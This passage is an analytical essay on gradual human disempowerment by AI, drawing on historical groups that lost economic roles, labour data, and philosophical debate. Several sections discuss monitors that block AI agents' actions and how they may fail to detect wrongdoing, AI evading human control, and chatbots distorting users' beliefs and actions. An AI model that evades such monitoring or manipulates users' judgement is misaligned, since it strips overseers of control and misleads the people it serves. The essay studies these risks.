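Aligned AI would make Davidson's optimism about elites much more reasonable, because owners could let it compete freely and still collect the proceeds. If alignment stays expensive, rivals have to agree to bear the cost together. Davidson thinks they could, since few states and companies lead in AI and governments can regulate companies. One of the paper's authors is less hopeful, because there is usually no obviously fair way to divide the gains from cooperation, so rivals may fail to agree even when all would benefit.

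They may also have little time to negotiate. A country that spends 30% of its output on keeping people in control falls to about half its rival's size after two doublings, which would take two months in an economy like Hanson's.

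## What happened to groups that lost their economic role

Nobody has seen an economy that runs without people, but machines and new industries have made particular groups unnecessary. Some of those groups almost vanished, while others stayed rich or kept their political influence. None faced quite what people would face if machines did all the work, so each case is only partly comparable.

### Working horses

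American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million in 1960, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). Tractors supplied 11% of the pulling power on farms in 1920 and 97% in 1960.

Part of this loss was only relative. Total pulling power rose more than fourfold between 1910 and 1960, so even if horses and mules had still supplied as much power as in 1910, tractors would have cut their share to about 18%. Their share actually fell to 3% because farmers also stopped keeping them. A farm horse ate the crop from about three acres each year. Horses and mules used 93 million acres of cropland at the peak in 1915 but only 5 million in 1960, and farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people.

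Horses and mules never quite ran out of work. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that horse-drawn machines still did 12% of the planting done with corn and cotton planters in 1956. But two-thirds of the farms that used horses or mules worked them on fewer than ten days that year, and a few days' work doesn't pay for a year's feed. Barnett worries that people, too, could still do useful work but not earn enough to support themselves.

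The early decline in horses and mules probably came mostly from owners breeding fewer of them. In 1940, the number killed for pet food in inspected slaughterhouses equaled only 6% of that year's fall in the horse and mule population. Between 1948 and 1958, it averaged about 40% of the annual fall.

Unlike people, horses owned nothing, had no votes and couldn't refuse to be sold. The Horse Association of America campaigned against tractors, but horses had no say in what it asked for. Farm workers are a closer comparison. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor saved the labour of at least 1.7 million of them. Those workers could vote and look for jobs in factories and offices. Their experience supports the view that people will still be needed, but only while there are other jobs that machines can't do.

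By 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses again, nearly all of them kept for recreation. So a group can recover if people enjoy having it around, although owners still decide how many horses there are.

### Landed aristocrats

Unlike the horses, Britain's great landowners had property and political power. In the 1870s about 7,000 people owned roughly four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom, and their class dominated Parliament. But farming's share of Britain's national income fell from about a fifth in 1851 to about 6% in 1901. Cheap imported grain also cut the price of wheat by more than half between the early 1870s and 1894.

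The landowners lost political power more slowly. The House of Lords could block almost any bill until 1911, when Parliament limited it to delaying most bills. In 1999 all but 92 hereditary peers lost their seats. But many landowning families stayed rich. The land campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England. The luckiest had land that was valuable in the new economy, such as coalfields or, in the case of the Dukes of Westminster, a large part of central London.

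This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, and it supports Hanson's hope that people can live well on what they own. It also fits Beren's claim that newcomers dilute the old owners' share, though this took more than a century.

Property alone didn't protect a declining class. Russia's nobles had land and political influence, but the Bolsheviks seized their estates without compensation in 1917. Britain's landowners had a veto in Parliament while their economic role shrank, and they made concessions often enough to avoid a revolution.

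Aristocrats could also marry the people who were replacing them. In 1895 the Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt, an American railway heiress, and her family's money helped restore his palace. Wealth that belonged to AIs couldn't return to human families through marriage. An economy that doubled every month would also give old owners far less time to find better investments.

### Indigenous peoples of North America

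Kulveit and colleagues use the Indigenous cultures of North America as an example of relative disempowerment. These cultures are in some ways livelier than ever and have closer ties with one another, but they have little political influence. In the 2020 census, 9.7 million Americans, about 3% of the population, identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or along with another race.

The example is accurate about the present, but it leaves out that many of these peoples first went through something much closer to absolute disempowerment.

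European traders around the Great Lakes once relied on Native hunters for furs, and Britain and France wanted Native allies in their wars. After the War of 1812, the United States had little need for Native hunters or allies, and settlers wanted Native land. The Cherokee had a written constitution and treaties that recognised their territory, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there. The federal government removed them anyway. In 1838 soldiers drove about 16,000 Cherokee from their homes, and perhaps 4,000 died during the removal.

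Native Americans later lost land with less use of military force. From 1887 the U.S. government divided reservations into family plots and sold much of the remaining land to settlers as surplus. Many families then sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Native landholdings fell from 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. Congress made all Native Americans citizens in 1924, but Arizona and New Mexico kept many of them from voting until 1948, long after they had lost most of their land.

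The case of Native Americans is weak evidence about automation, because disease and conquest did most of the damage and settlers would have wanted the land however useful its inhabitants were. It is better evidence about what happens when a much stronger group wants the same resources, so it is discouraging for people who expect machines to compete with humans for land and energy. There has been some recovery, however, as tribes that kept their legal status as governments have used it to build casino businesses that together take in more than $40 billion a year.

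### States that live on oil

Researchers can compare oil-rich countries with dozens of others, so the evidence goes beyond a few individual cases. The idea they test goes back to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, which Smith and Waldner discuss in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. A government that doesn't depend on taxes can use its oil money to buy off pressure groups and coerce dissidents. The "intelligence curse" extends this idea to governments that get their revenue from AI.

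Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, looks at 104 countries that were authoritarian in 1960 or when they later became independent. Of these, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic by 2008. Ross also cites a meta-analysis that pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a negative and robust effect on democracy.

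Oil countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil, so Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with itself over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of them and to rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

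Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and came to a different conclusion. Oil countries had become more democratic since the 1970s, but countries without oil had done so much faster. Someone looking only at the oil countries might think oil had helped them democratise.

They also argue that most of the two centuries of data can't tell us much. No country produced significant amounts of oil before 1918, and foreign companies kept a large part of the profits until governments took over the industry in the 1970s. One estimate they cite is that governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The pattern changed soon afterwards:

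| Period | Oil income that counts as "oil-rich" | How often countries became democratic |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | $100 a person | About equally often with and without oil |
| After 1980 | $100 a person | More than twice as often without oil |
| After 1980 | $500 a person | Five times as often without oil |

If this is right, the danger comes more from who collects the money than from the resource itself. Citizens of an automated economy might have more to fear from a government that owned the AI companies than from one that had to bargain with those companies for taxes.

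Andersen and Ross estimate that oil income has a modest average effect on democracy. They use a scale from 0 to 100, on which the average country scores 46. When oil income rises by about $2,600 a person, which is one standard deviation, a country's score falls by about one point over five years if the effect begins after 1980, and by 4.7 points if it begins after 1984. The estimate deserves some caution because it changes nearly fivefold with the choice of starting year. But Andersen and Ross think these models understate the true effect, because the average includes democracies, which oil may not harm.

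Other researchers doubt that oil has a general effect on democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found signs of a curse only when they didn't control for pre-existing institutions. Democracy has weakened in Guyana, where oil companies recently made enormous discoveries, but in *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) blame ethnic divisions and winner-take-all elections rather than oil.

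Smith and Waldner think the resource curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there it reflects survivorship bias. Small sheikhdoms with oil survived as separate countries, while similar ones without it tended to be absorbed by their neighbours, so we can't know whether they would have become democracies. Elsewhere, oil producers such as Mexico and Indonesia did democratise.

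Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, believe researchers may be further from a consensus on the political resource curse than they were a decade earlier. The best-supported claim is the narrow one that oil money helps existing autocrats stay in power. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, accept this claim, though they see no agreement on the curse itself.

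Norway is the usual counterexample. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names it alongside Botswana as a country that prospered while other resource-rich economies did badly. Norwegian men could vote by 1898 and women by 1913, more than half a century before anyone found the country's first big oil field, so voters already controlled the government when the oil money arrived. The government saved much of that money in a fund that was worth about $2 trillion in 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian.

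But Norway still needs its people, because it taxes their wages and its hospitals and schools depend on their work. Oil removes only one of a government's reasons to listen to its citizens, so the modest effects in these studies don't show how large the effect would be if AI removed every reason.

### Why rulers widened the vote

Tilly's account suggests that people won the vote because rulers needed their work, taxes and military service. If so, they might lose it once rulers no longer need them. Britain's 1918 reform fits this account well. It came near the end of a war in which millions of men had served, and it raised the number of voters from about 8 million to 21 million. It also let men who had served in the war vote at 19.

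The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. In their account, handing out money wouldn't have been enough, because the poor can threaten revolt only now and then, perhaps during a bad harvest or a lost war, and they know that the rich can cancel any payments once the threat passes. Giving them the vote is a more believable promise because it lets them set taxes themselves in later years. Britain's voting reform of 1832 fits this account. It followed a revolution in France and riots at home, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted to prevent a revolution.

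Both accounts often fit the same events. The 1918 reform, for example, also came a few months after the Russian Revolution. Neither account explains why women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893, when the government faced no great war or uprising. They had campaigned and petitioned for it, so persuasion must sometimes matter too, at least where existing voters are willing to listen.

The two theories differ more about the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an elite owns $100 billion. Revolutionaries have a 20% chance of taking all of it, and a wider vote would cost the elite $15 billion in taxes. The expected loss from a revolt is $20 billion, so the elite is better off widening the vote. If machine police cut the chance of a successful revolt to 1%, the expected loss falls to $1 billion, and the elite is better off refusing. If the poor already have the vote, the elite could gain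 a net $14 billion by abolishing it. The fear-of-revolt account therefore predicts that elites would try to take votes away, unless courts, habit or divisions among themselves made this difficult.

Tilly's account is less clear about rights that people already have. A ruler who no longer needs conscripts or taxpayers has no reason to grant new rights, but he might leave old ones alone as long as they burden him little.

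Research on oil gives some support to the milder prediction. Most studies that Ross reviews find that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic. Results for existing democracies are mixed, and in some studies oil makes them more stable. The evidence that rulers who don't need people withhold the vote is therefore stronger than the evidence that they take it back. However, no oil state has had an army that could put down a revolt without human soldiers, so this research can't show what an elite would do if it had nothing to fear.

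### Pensioners

Retired people are the strongest evidence that a group can stop working and still keep its income and influence. Social Security, the American public pension system, accounts for about a fifth of federal spending. In the 2020 presidential election, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24.

In 1959 about 35% of Americans aged 65 and over were poor by the official measure, and today about 10% are. Poverty fell because Congress raised their pensions, not because they became more useful to employers. Congress kept paying those pensions even as the number of workers per recipient fell from about five in 1960 to fewer than three today.

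Voters can't protect their pensions if the government has no money. Greece had to cut its pensions repeatedly after 2010, when foreign lenders set the terms of its rescue. An automated economy should have less trouble paying pensions, because it would produce much more for each person it supported.

Pensioners have a weaker legal claim to their income than many of them think. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, paid into Social Security for 19 years. In 1956 the United States deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his pension. The Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension in 1960, ruling that contributors have no property right to future benefits. Congress can cut pensions, but it rarely does because pensioners and their families would vote against members who did.

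Workers pay for pensions partly for two reasons that would not apply to an AI. The recipients include their own parents, whom they might otherwise have to support themselves. Workers also expect to grow old, so voting to cut pensions would mean cutting their own.

Retired people can also rely on the bargaining power of the young. French workers have gone on strike over pension reforms many times, and the government has to take these strikes seriously because it needs trains and refineries to run. If everybody were retired, nobody could strike. Pensioners are good evidence that people can keep influence without working, but only in a society where their relatives still work.

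### Which conditions went with better outcomes

The table compares the groups on four conditions that might have protected them.

| Group | Property | Votes | Ability to resist | Kinship with those gaining power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm horses, 1918–1960 | None | None | None | None | Numbers fell by about 90% |
| Cherokee, 1830s | Land under treaty | None | Limited | Little | Forced removal and many deaths |
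| Russian nobles, 1917 | Large estates | Some political power | Lost with the army's support | Little | Lost their estates |
| Citizens of Gulf oil monarchies | Some, plus state benefits | Few or none | Limited | Some | Often well off, with little say |
| British landowners | Large estates | Votes and a veto until 1911 | Considerable | Marriage and shared schools | Less power, but many stayed rich |
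| American pensioners | Homes and savings | Full, and heavily used | Through working relatives | Very strong | Kept income and influence |

There are too few cases to separate the effects of these conditions, especially since groups that had one often had others. But property alone clearly wasn't enough. The Cherokee and the Russian nobles both had a recognised claim to their land and lost it to people who controlled the soldiers. Groups with votes tended to keep political influence as well as an income, although Gulf citizens show that a group can be comfortable without votes.

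Kinship is the most worrying condition, because it was strongest in the case with the best outcome and AIs could hardly share it with us. Emulations might share it, at least while they remembered having human families.

When a group gained political power also seems to matter. British landowners and Norwegian voters had it before the economy changed, and they used it to shape the terms of that change. Native Americans gained the vote only after they had lost most of their land, and they didn't get the land back by voting.

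## What can be measured today

British landowners and Norwegian voters did better because they had power early, so it would be useful to know whether people have already begun to lose influence to AI.

If digital systems have begun to make people less relevant, young workers would probably notice first, because employers can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone. Later, labour's share of income would fall, even while the economy grew. In offices, AI would propose more of the decisions and staff would overrule it less often. At home, people would ask AI what to think of a husband or a boss and act on the answer. Researchers have some data on each of these signs, but all of them can also have causes unrelated to AI.

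### Fewer beginners in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sort occupations into five groups by how easily language models could take over their tasks, then compare how employment in each group changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

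Between 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to 2022 levels, young people's employment is now about 19% lower in the exposed jobs than in the others. Experienced workers have no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but didn't dismiss more, and base pay hardly changed.

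The best evidence that AI is responsible for the fall in young workers' employment comes from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the model. It was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly work on tasks with the model, though newer usage data make this second finding less clear.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also checked several rival explanations. The table compares young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with their growth in the least exposed fifth. The ranges are calculated from the reported standard errors.

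| What the comparison adjusts for | Difference in growth | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education makes the most difference. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so anything that hurts young graduates in general would look like an effect of AI. But AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the real effect. We can't tell from the payroll data which is true, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

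The timing also makes it harder to blame AI for the fall in junior hiring. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out. He suspects remote work, and the New York Fed has found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* traces the decline in graduates' advantage back to the 2010s. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that occupations exposed to AI had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall is new. Adjusting for remote work also removes only a small part of the gap they found.

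A Census Bureau working paper, *You’re (not) Hired*, finds a similar pattern in government records. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI. This makes it less likely that the gap is peculiar to ADP's customers. But hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, and in September 2023 only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau they used AI. Few employers could have replaced beginners with it so early. Some may have hired less because they expected AI to improve, but Deming's explanation fits an immediate fall at least as well.

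The payroll study could also make the net loss look larger than it is, because its main sample contains only firms that existed throughout the period. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses appear before job creation, and compares existing firms with new ones across 84 industries after 1978. If AI leads people to found companies that hire beginners, a sample of older firms will miss those jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they concede that ADP's customers may not fully represent new businesses.

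### Why graduate unemployment hasn't jumped

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses a national household survey to study graduates who entered the job market in summer 2026. It covers people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education. Unemployment in this group is always nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so the paper compares summer 2026 with earlier summers.

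The rate was 7.3%, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*. Summer averages since 2022 have ranged from 6.3% to 7.8%, as TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* reports.

Fairlie and Wu also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who have no degree. If unemployment rose equally in all three groups, a weak economy would be a better explanation than AI. They found no significant extra rise among recent graduates, even when they counted the "sidelined unemployed", who want a job but aren't actively looking for one. They did find some evidence of a link with remote work.

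This result and the payroll study's can both be right, though they seem to conflict. A graduate who would have become a junior programmer may work in a bar instead, in which case she is neither in an exposed occupation nor unemployed. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. A modest effect can also go undetected in a survey, and Fairlie and Wu don't rule out larger effects later.

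The graduate's change of occupation could matter more for human relevance than her unemployment. She has an income in her new occupation, but she isn't learning to do what experienced programmers do. If enough firms stop training beginners, they will have few people left who can judge what AI produces.

### What the national figures can and can't detect

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that the labour share for businesses outside farming averaged about 62% in the second half of the twentieth century and had fallen to 53.8% by the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues' steadier figure of about 60% covers a different part of the economy. The long-run wage models predict a fall like this, but most of it happened before ChatGPT was released. Economists blame imports, weaker unions and the growth of companies that need few workers,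 among other causes.

The losses in the payroll study would barely change the labour share. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them had exposed jobs in 2022. If AI caused the whole 19% gap and nobody affected found other work, about 1% of jobs would disappear (10% × 57% × 19%). Beginners earn less than average, so with output unchanged the labour share would fall by half a percentage point at most. It has moved by more than that for many other reasons, so the replacement of people by AI would be well under way before it showed clearly in the labour share.

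The Census Bureau's survey of businesses is more sensitive to new technology, but its question about AI has changed. It originally asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about any business function, so a bakery that uses a chatbot only to write job adverts could now answer yes. The share answering yes to the new question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. That is fast growth, but comparing 22% with the 3.7% recorded under the original question in 2023 would exaggerate it.

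Adoption is also a poor measure of influence. The bakery counts as one firm using AI, and so does a bank that lets AI decide who gets a loan.

### Research that Claude "leads"

AI companies are the most likely place for people to hand over important work early. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution to use without human involvement.

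Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. (Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March.) More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Anthropic had its own models make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. A model might overstate AI's contribution, or miss a discussion in which a researcher rejected earlier attempts. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and that the industry has no standard method.

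The index might also rise without people doing any less. Suppose a team completes 100 tasks a month, and Claude then leads 35 more that nobody would have had time for. If the index counts tasks equally, Claude now leads 26% of the work (35 out of 135), although the team does as much as before. Still, a jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to be rating error unless the raters' standards changed a great deal.

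Doing research is different from having authority over it. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to safety. Claude could run every safety experiment while people alone set that share. It could also do almost no research but have great authority, for example if managers always funded the first project on a list it had ranked.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that METR's outside review found AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This suggests the company still needs human expertise, but it doesn't show how often people use that expertise to overrule Claude.

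The company's monitoring figures come closer to measuring authority. About 30,000 agents work on its main internal platform at any one time. A monitor checks each action beforehand, and in August it blocked some 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. No staff could read a billion decisions in a month, so software must do nearly all the blocking, though people set up the system and can presumably change it. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those cases reach a person.

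Outsiders depend on companies to publish such numbers. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary" releases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for oversight as well as output. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff, a counterpart to the labour share within a single laboratory.

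### Conversations that could weaken a person's judgement

*Who's in Charge?*, by Duvenaud and researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, studies a more personal kind of disempowerment. A Claude model screened about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for three dangers and rated how serious each one was, without showing the researchers the private text.

| Danger | Example | Severe cases |
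|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a user's theory that her neighbours are spying on her | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted values | The AI tells her that her partner is a bad person, and she adopts the verdict | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The AI writes the message that ends the relationship, and she sends it unchanged | About 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in roughly one in 50 to 70 conversations. Problems arose most often when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Severe cases of the first kind are rare, but a service with 10 million conversations a day would still have about 7,700 of them daily.

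The classifier rated the potential for harm because a transcript usually ends before anyone can see what the user did. A woman who sends the AI's message unchanged, for instance, may have found that it expressed what she felt. The study also covers only one company's product and has no human baseline. Friends, horoscopes and newspapers distort people's judgement too, and nobody knows how often they do so compared with the study's rate of one in 1,300 conversations.

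Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, which is more worrying than the rates themselves. Signs of this potential also became more common over time, although the researchers couldn't say why. If people like advice that weakens their judgement, a company that trains its AI to please them may make the problem worse. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' claim that culture could drift without anyone forcing it to, but only by suggesting a possible mechanism. The study didn't measure whether users had less influence on anything outside their own lives.

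### AI that persuades better than people

In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people often tell researchers they have changed their minds when they wouldn't give any money to support their new opinion.

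*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al.) reports an earlier experiment with nearly 77,000 British adults. It found that AI persuades largely by making many factual claims, and that the methods that made it most persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

These results remove one reason to think that people would keep control of culture, the belief that only people can really move other people. But participants in an experiment have agreed to listen. A political party would first have to get voters to open the conversation, and its opponents would have AI too. The researchers also chose what the AI argued for, as a billionaire or a government could, so the findings support fears of concentrated power at least as much as fears that humanity as a whole will lose its influence.

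### Why nobody has a measure of human influence

Unemployment is fairly easy to count because surveyors can ask people whether they have a job. Influence is harder to measure because it depends on what would have happened if people had wanted something else. If an AI runs a town's water supply and the water is always clean, it may keep the water clean because the residents want that, or because clean water suits its own goals. The records would look the same in both cases until the residents wanted something different.

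The AI may also influence what the residents want. If it persuaded them to want what it was going to do anyway, a survey would show that they got everything they asked for.

Adding up influence across a society is harder still, because different kinds of influence have no common unit. If a worker loses her job but gains the vote, there is no standard way to weigh the loss against the gain. It is also unclear whose influence to count. If one president commanded a loyal army of machines, humanity's total influence might be as great as ever, even though nearly everyone had lost theirs.

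### A measure for a single organisation

Inside one organisation, it is easier to see who decides what. For example, an auditor could ask who can start, veto or reverse a decision at a charity that uses AI to find and assess grant applicants.

To start a decision, staff must be able to get a grant considered, which they can't do if the AI alone draws up the list of applicants. A veto counts only if someone has the time and knowledge to use it, and an employee with 40 seconds per file doesn't. To test reversal, the auditor could cancel a grant and record how long the cancellation takes and what it costs. If nobody remembers how the charity assessed applicants before it had AI, staff may be able to cancel a single grant but not return to the old system.

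The auditor should also count how often staff use the veto. A low count could mean that the AI does what staff want or that they have stopped reading. To distinguish the two, a panel could examine a random sample of proposals each year without seeing the AI's recommendation. In this invented example, the panel agrees with every staff veto but finds other proposals that staff should have vetoed.

| Year | Grants that staff put forward | Staff veto | Panel would veto | Share of bad proposals that staff stop |
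|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 12% | 83% |
| 2 | 30% | 4% | 5% | 80% |
| 3 | 10% | 1% | 8% | 13% |

Between the first and second years the veto rate more than halves because the AI has improved, while the staff remain nearly as good at catching bad proposals. In the third year the staff have largely lost control, but a manager who saw only the veto rate might think the AI had improved again. Anthropic's rate of one block in 47,000 is ambiguous in the same way, since it may be that the agents rarely do anything wrong or that the monitor rarely detects it.

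The auditor would have to give large grants more weight than small ones, or staff could appear to be in charge by vetoing trivial proposals. The panel's judgement could also drift if its members relied on AI in the rest of their work. Nobody has shown that these scores predict whose decision would prevail in a serious conflict, so organisations would have to test them before anyone relied on them.

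### What would count for and against each view

The six views make different predictions, though their supporters rarely spell them out. The table suggests some observations that should change people's minds.

| View | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People will still be needed as workers | Beginners' employment recovers while AI keeps spreading | Hiring and pay also fall for experienced workers in exposed jobs |
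| People can live well as owners | Small savers earn about the same returns as large investors | Small savers fall far behind, or AI-run businesses accumulate wealth of their own |
| People can keep up through enhancement | Teams of people and AI keep beating AI alone on long projects | Adding a person makes the work slower or worse |
| Competition displaces enhanced people too | Organisations that give up human control steadily take customers from the rest | Organisations that keep it hold their market share for many years |
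| Institutions stop serving people they don't need | Governments that come to rely less on taxing wages cut services or rights | They keep both, even when money is short |
| Misaligned AI and concentrated power are the real dangers | Leaders can still overrule AI when most people can't, or AI evades human control | Leaders also lose control, although their AI does as they ask |

Only the view about workers has much relevant data yet, and the evidence is mixed. The payroll gap widened from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026, which counts against the view. The lack of any gap among experienced workers and the normal summer for graduates count for it. If AI is causing the gap and keeps improving, the gap should spread to people in their thirties. If remote work is the cause, the gap should follow changes in remote work, however good AI becomes.

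Kulveit and Davidson disagree about what would happen to the people at the top, and the charity's reversal test could help show who is right. A chief executive could order her company to undo a few decisions made by AI, including some it strongly recommended. If she can get them undone but her employees can't, power has become concentrated, as Davidson expects. If she can't either, because no one understands the system well enough to run the company without it, Kulveit's concern looks more realistic.

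## How bad marginalisation would be and how much research it deserves

How much research marginalisation deserves depends partly on how bad it would be. Suppose that a century from now machines do all the work and make nearly all the decisions. A retired baker has a pleasant flat, excellent doctors and plenty of time for her grandchildren. She votes, though little depends on the result. If she is happy, it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. Some researchers think a future like hers could be a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, while others would welcome it.

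### What a comfortable person could lose

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three losses. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build a good life, with food, shelter and friends. Domination means that somebody has illegitimate power over them. A basketball coach who sets the training with the players' consent has power over them but doesn't dominate them. Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation.

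The baker can still build a good life, but she and everyone else have lost their influence over civilisation. Machines also dominate her if they could ruin her life without regard to her interests, even if they never do. Bales mostly leaves open how bad these losses are, but he notes that it matters who loses control, since a cruel dictator losing control is different from a democracy losing it.

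The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that even a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate us and so make us less free. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that this might not be so bad. Many religious believers think God could do anything to them, and they don't regard this as a misfortune. But they also believe that God is good by nature, whereas we would have to trust that somebody had trained the AI well.

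A comfortable future could still be an existential catastrophe as Bostrom defines it. His definition covers extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically destroys the potential of intelligent life from Earth to develop in desirable ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the resources within reach could support a trillion good lives at a time. If ten billion people live well and machines use everything else for projects that no person or machine enjoys, 99% of the good lives those resources could have supported are lost.

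People will count this as a loss only if they think it matters whether additional good lives exist. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses the opposing principle that morality is about making people happy, not about creating more happy people. On that view, little is wrong with the baker's world. But a strict version of the principle also gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, so most people would reject it.

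Control also lets people change their minds. If Europeans in 1700 had handed every decision to a machine that followed their values, it would have kept protecting slavery. A better machine would learn as its owners' values changed, but it would need a way to distinguish improvements from other changes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that people's preferences are poorly defined, easily changed and often in conflict, so it is hard to say what would benefit humanity as a whole.

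The baker herself may lose very little, since most people today already have almost no say in where civilisation is heading. If her world is a catastrophe, it is mainly a catastrophe for humanity as a group, or for everyone who might have lived later.

### Would aligned AI decide better?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects to the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. Once much more capable AI exists, he thinks leaving big decisions to people might be like leaving them to a ten-year-old. If the AI were aligned, he says, refusing to hand over those decisions could be "a grave mistake".

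He even expects aligned AI to increase people's effective control. A town that wants to stay dry might do better with an AI running its flood defences than with a council that misjudges the river. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) allows for this by separating control over AI from control over the things people care about, which they might keep even without controlling AI. Similarly, *Who's in Charge?* treats deference as disempowering only if it distorts people's beliefs, values or actions.

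Handing control to AI requires good evidence that the AI is aligned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society run by people achieves 70% of what it could, while one run by aligned AI would achieve 95% and one run by misaligned AI would achieve nothing. People should hand over control only if they are at least 74% sure that the AI is aligned (70 ÷ 95). If they could take control back after a mistake and still achieve 50%, they would need to be only 44% sure.

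The case for handing decisions to AI is much stronger while people can reverse them. Davidson's critics doubt that people would keep this ability, because the skills and institutions needed to take back control could disappear. Davidson agrees that the evidence of alignment should be strong. He also told a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author that AI might have to meet a higher standard than not seeking power.

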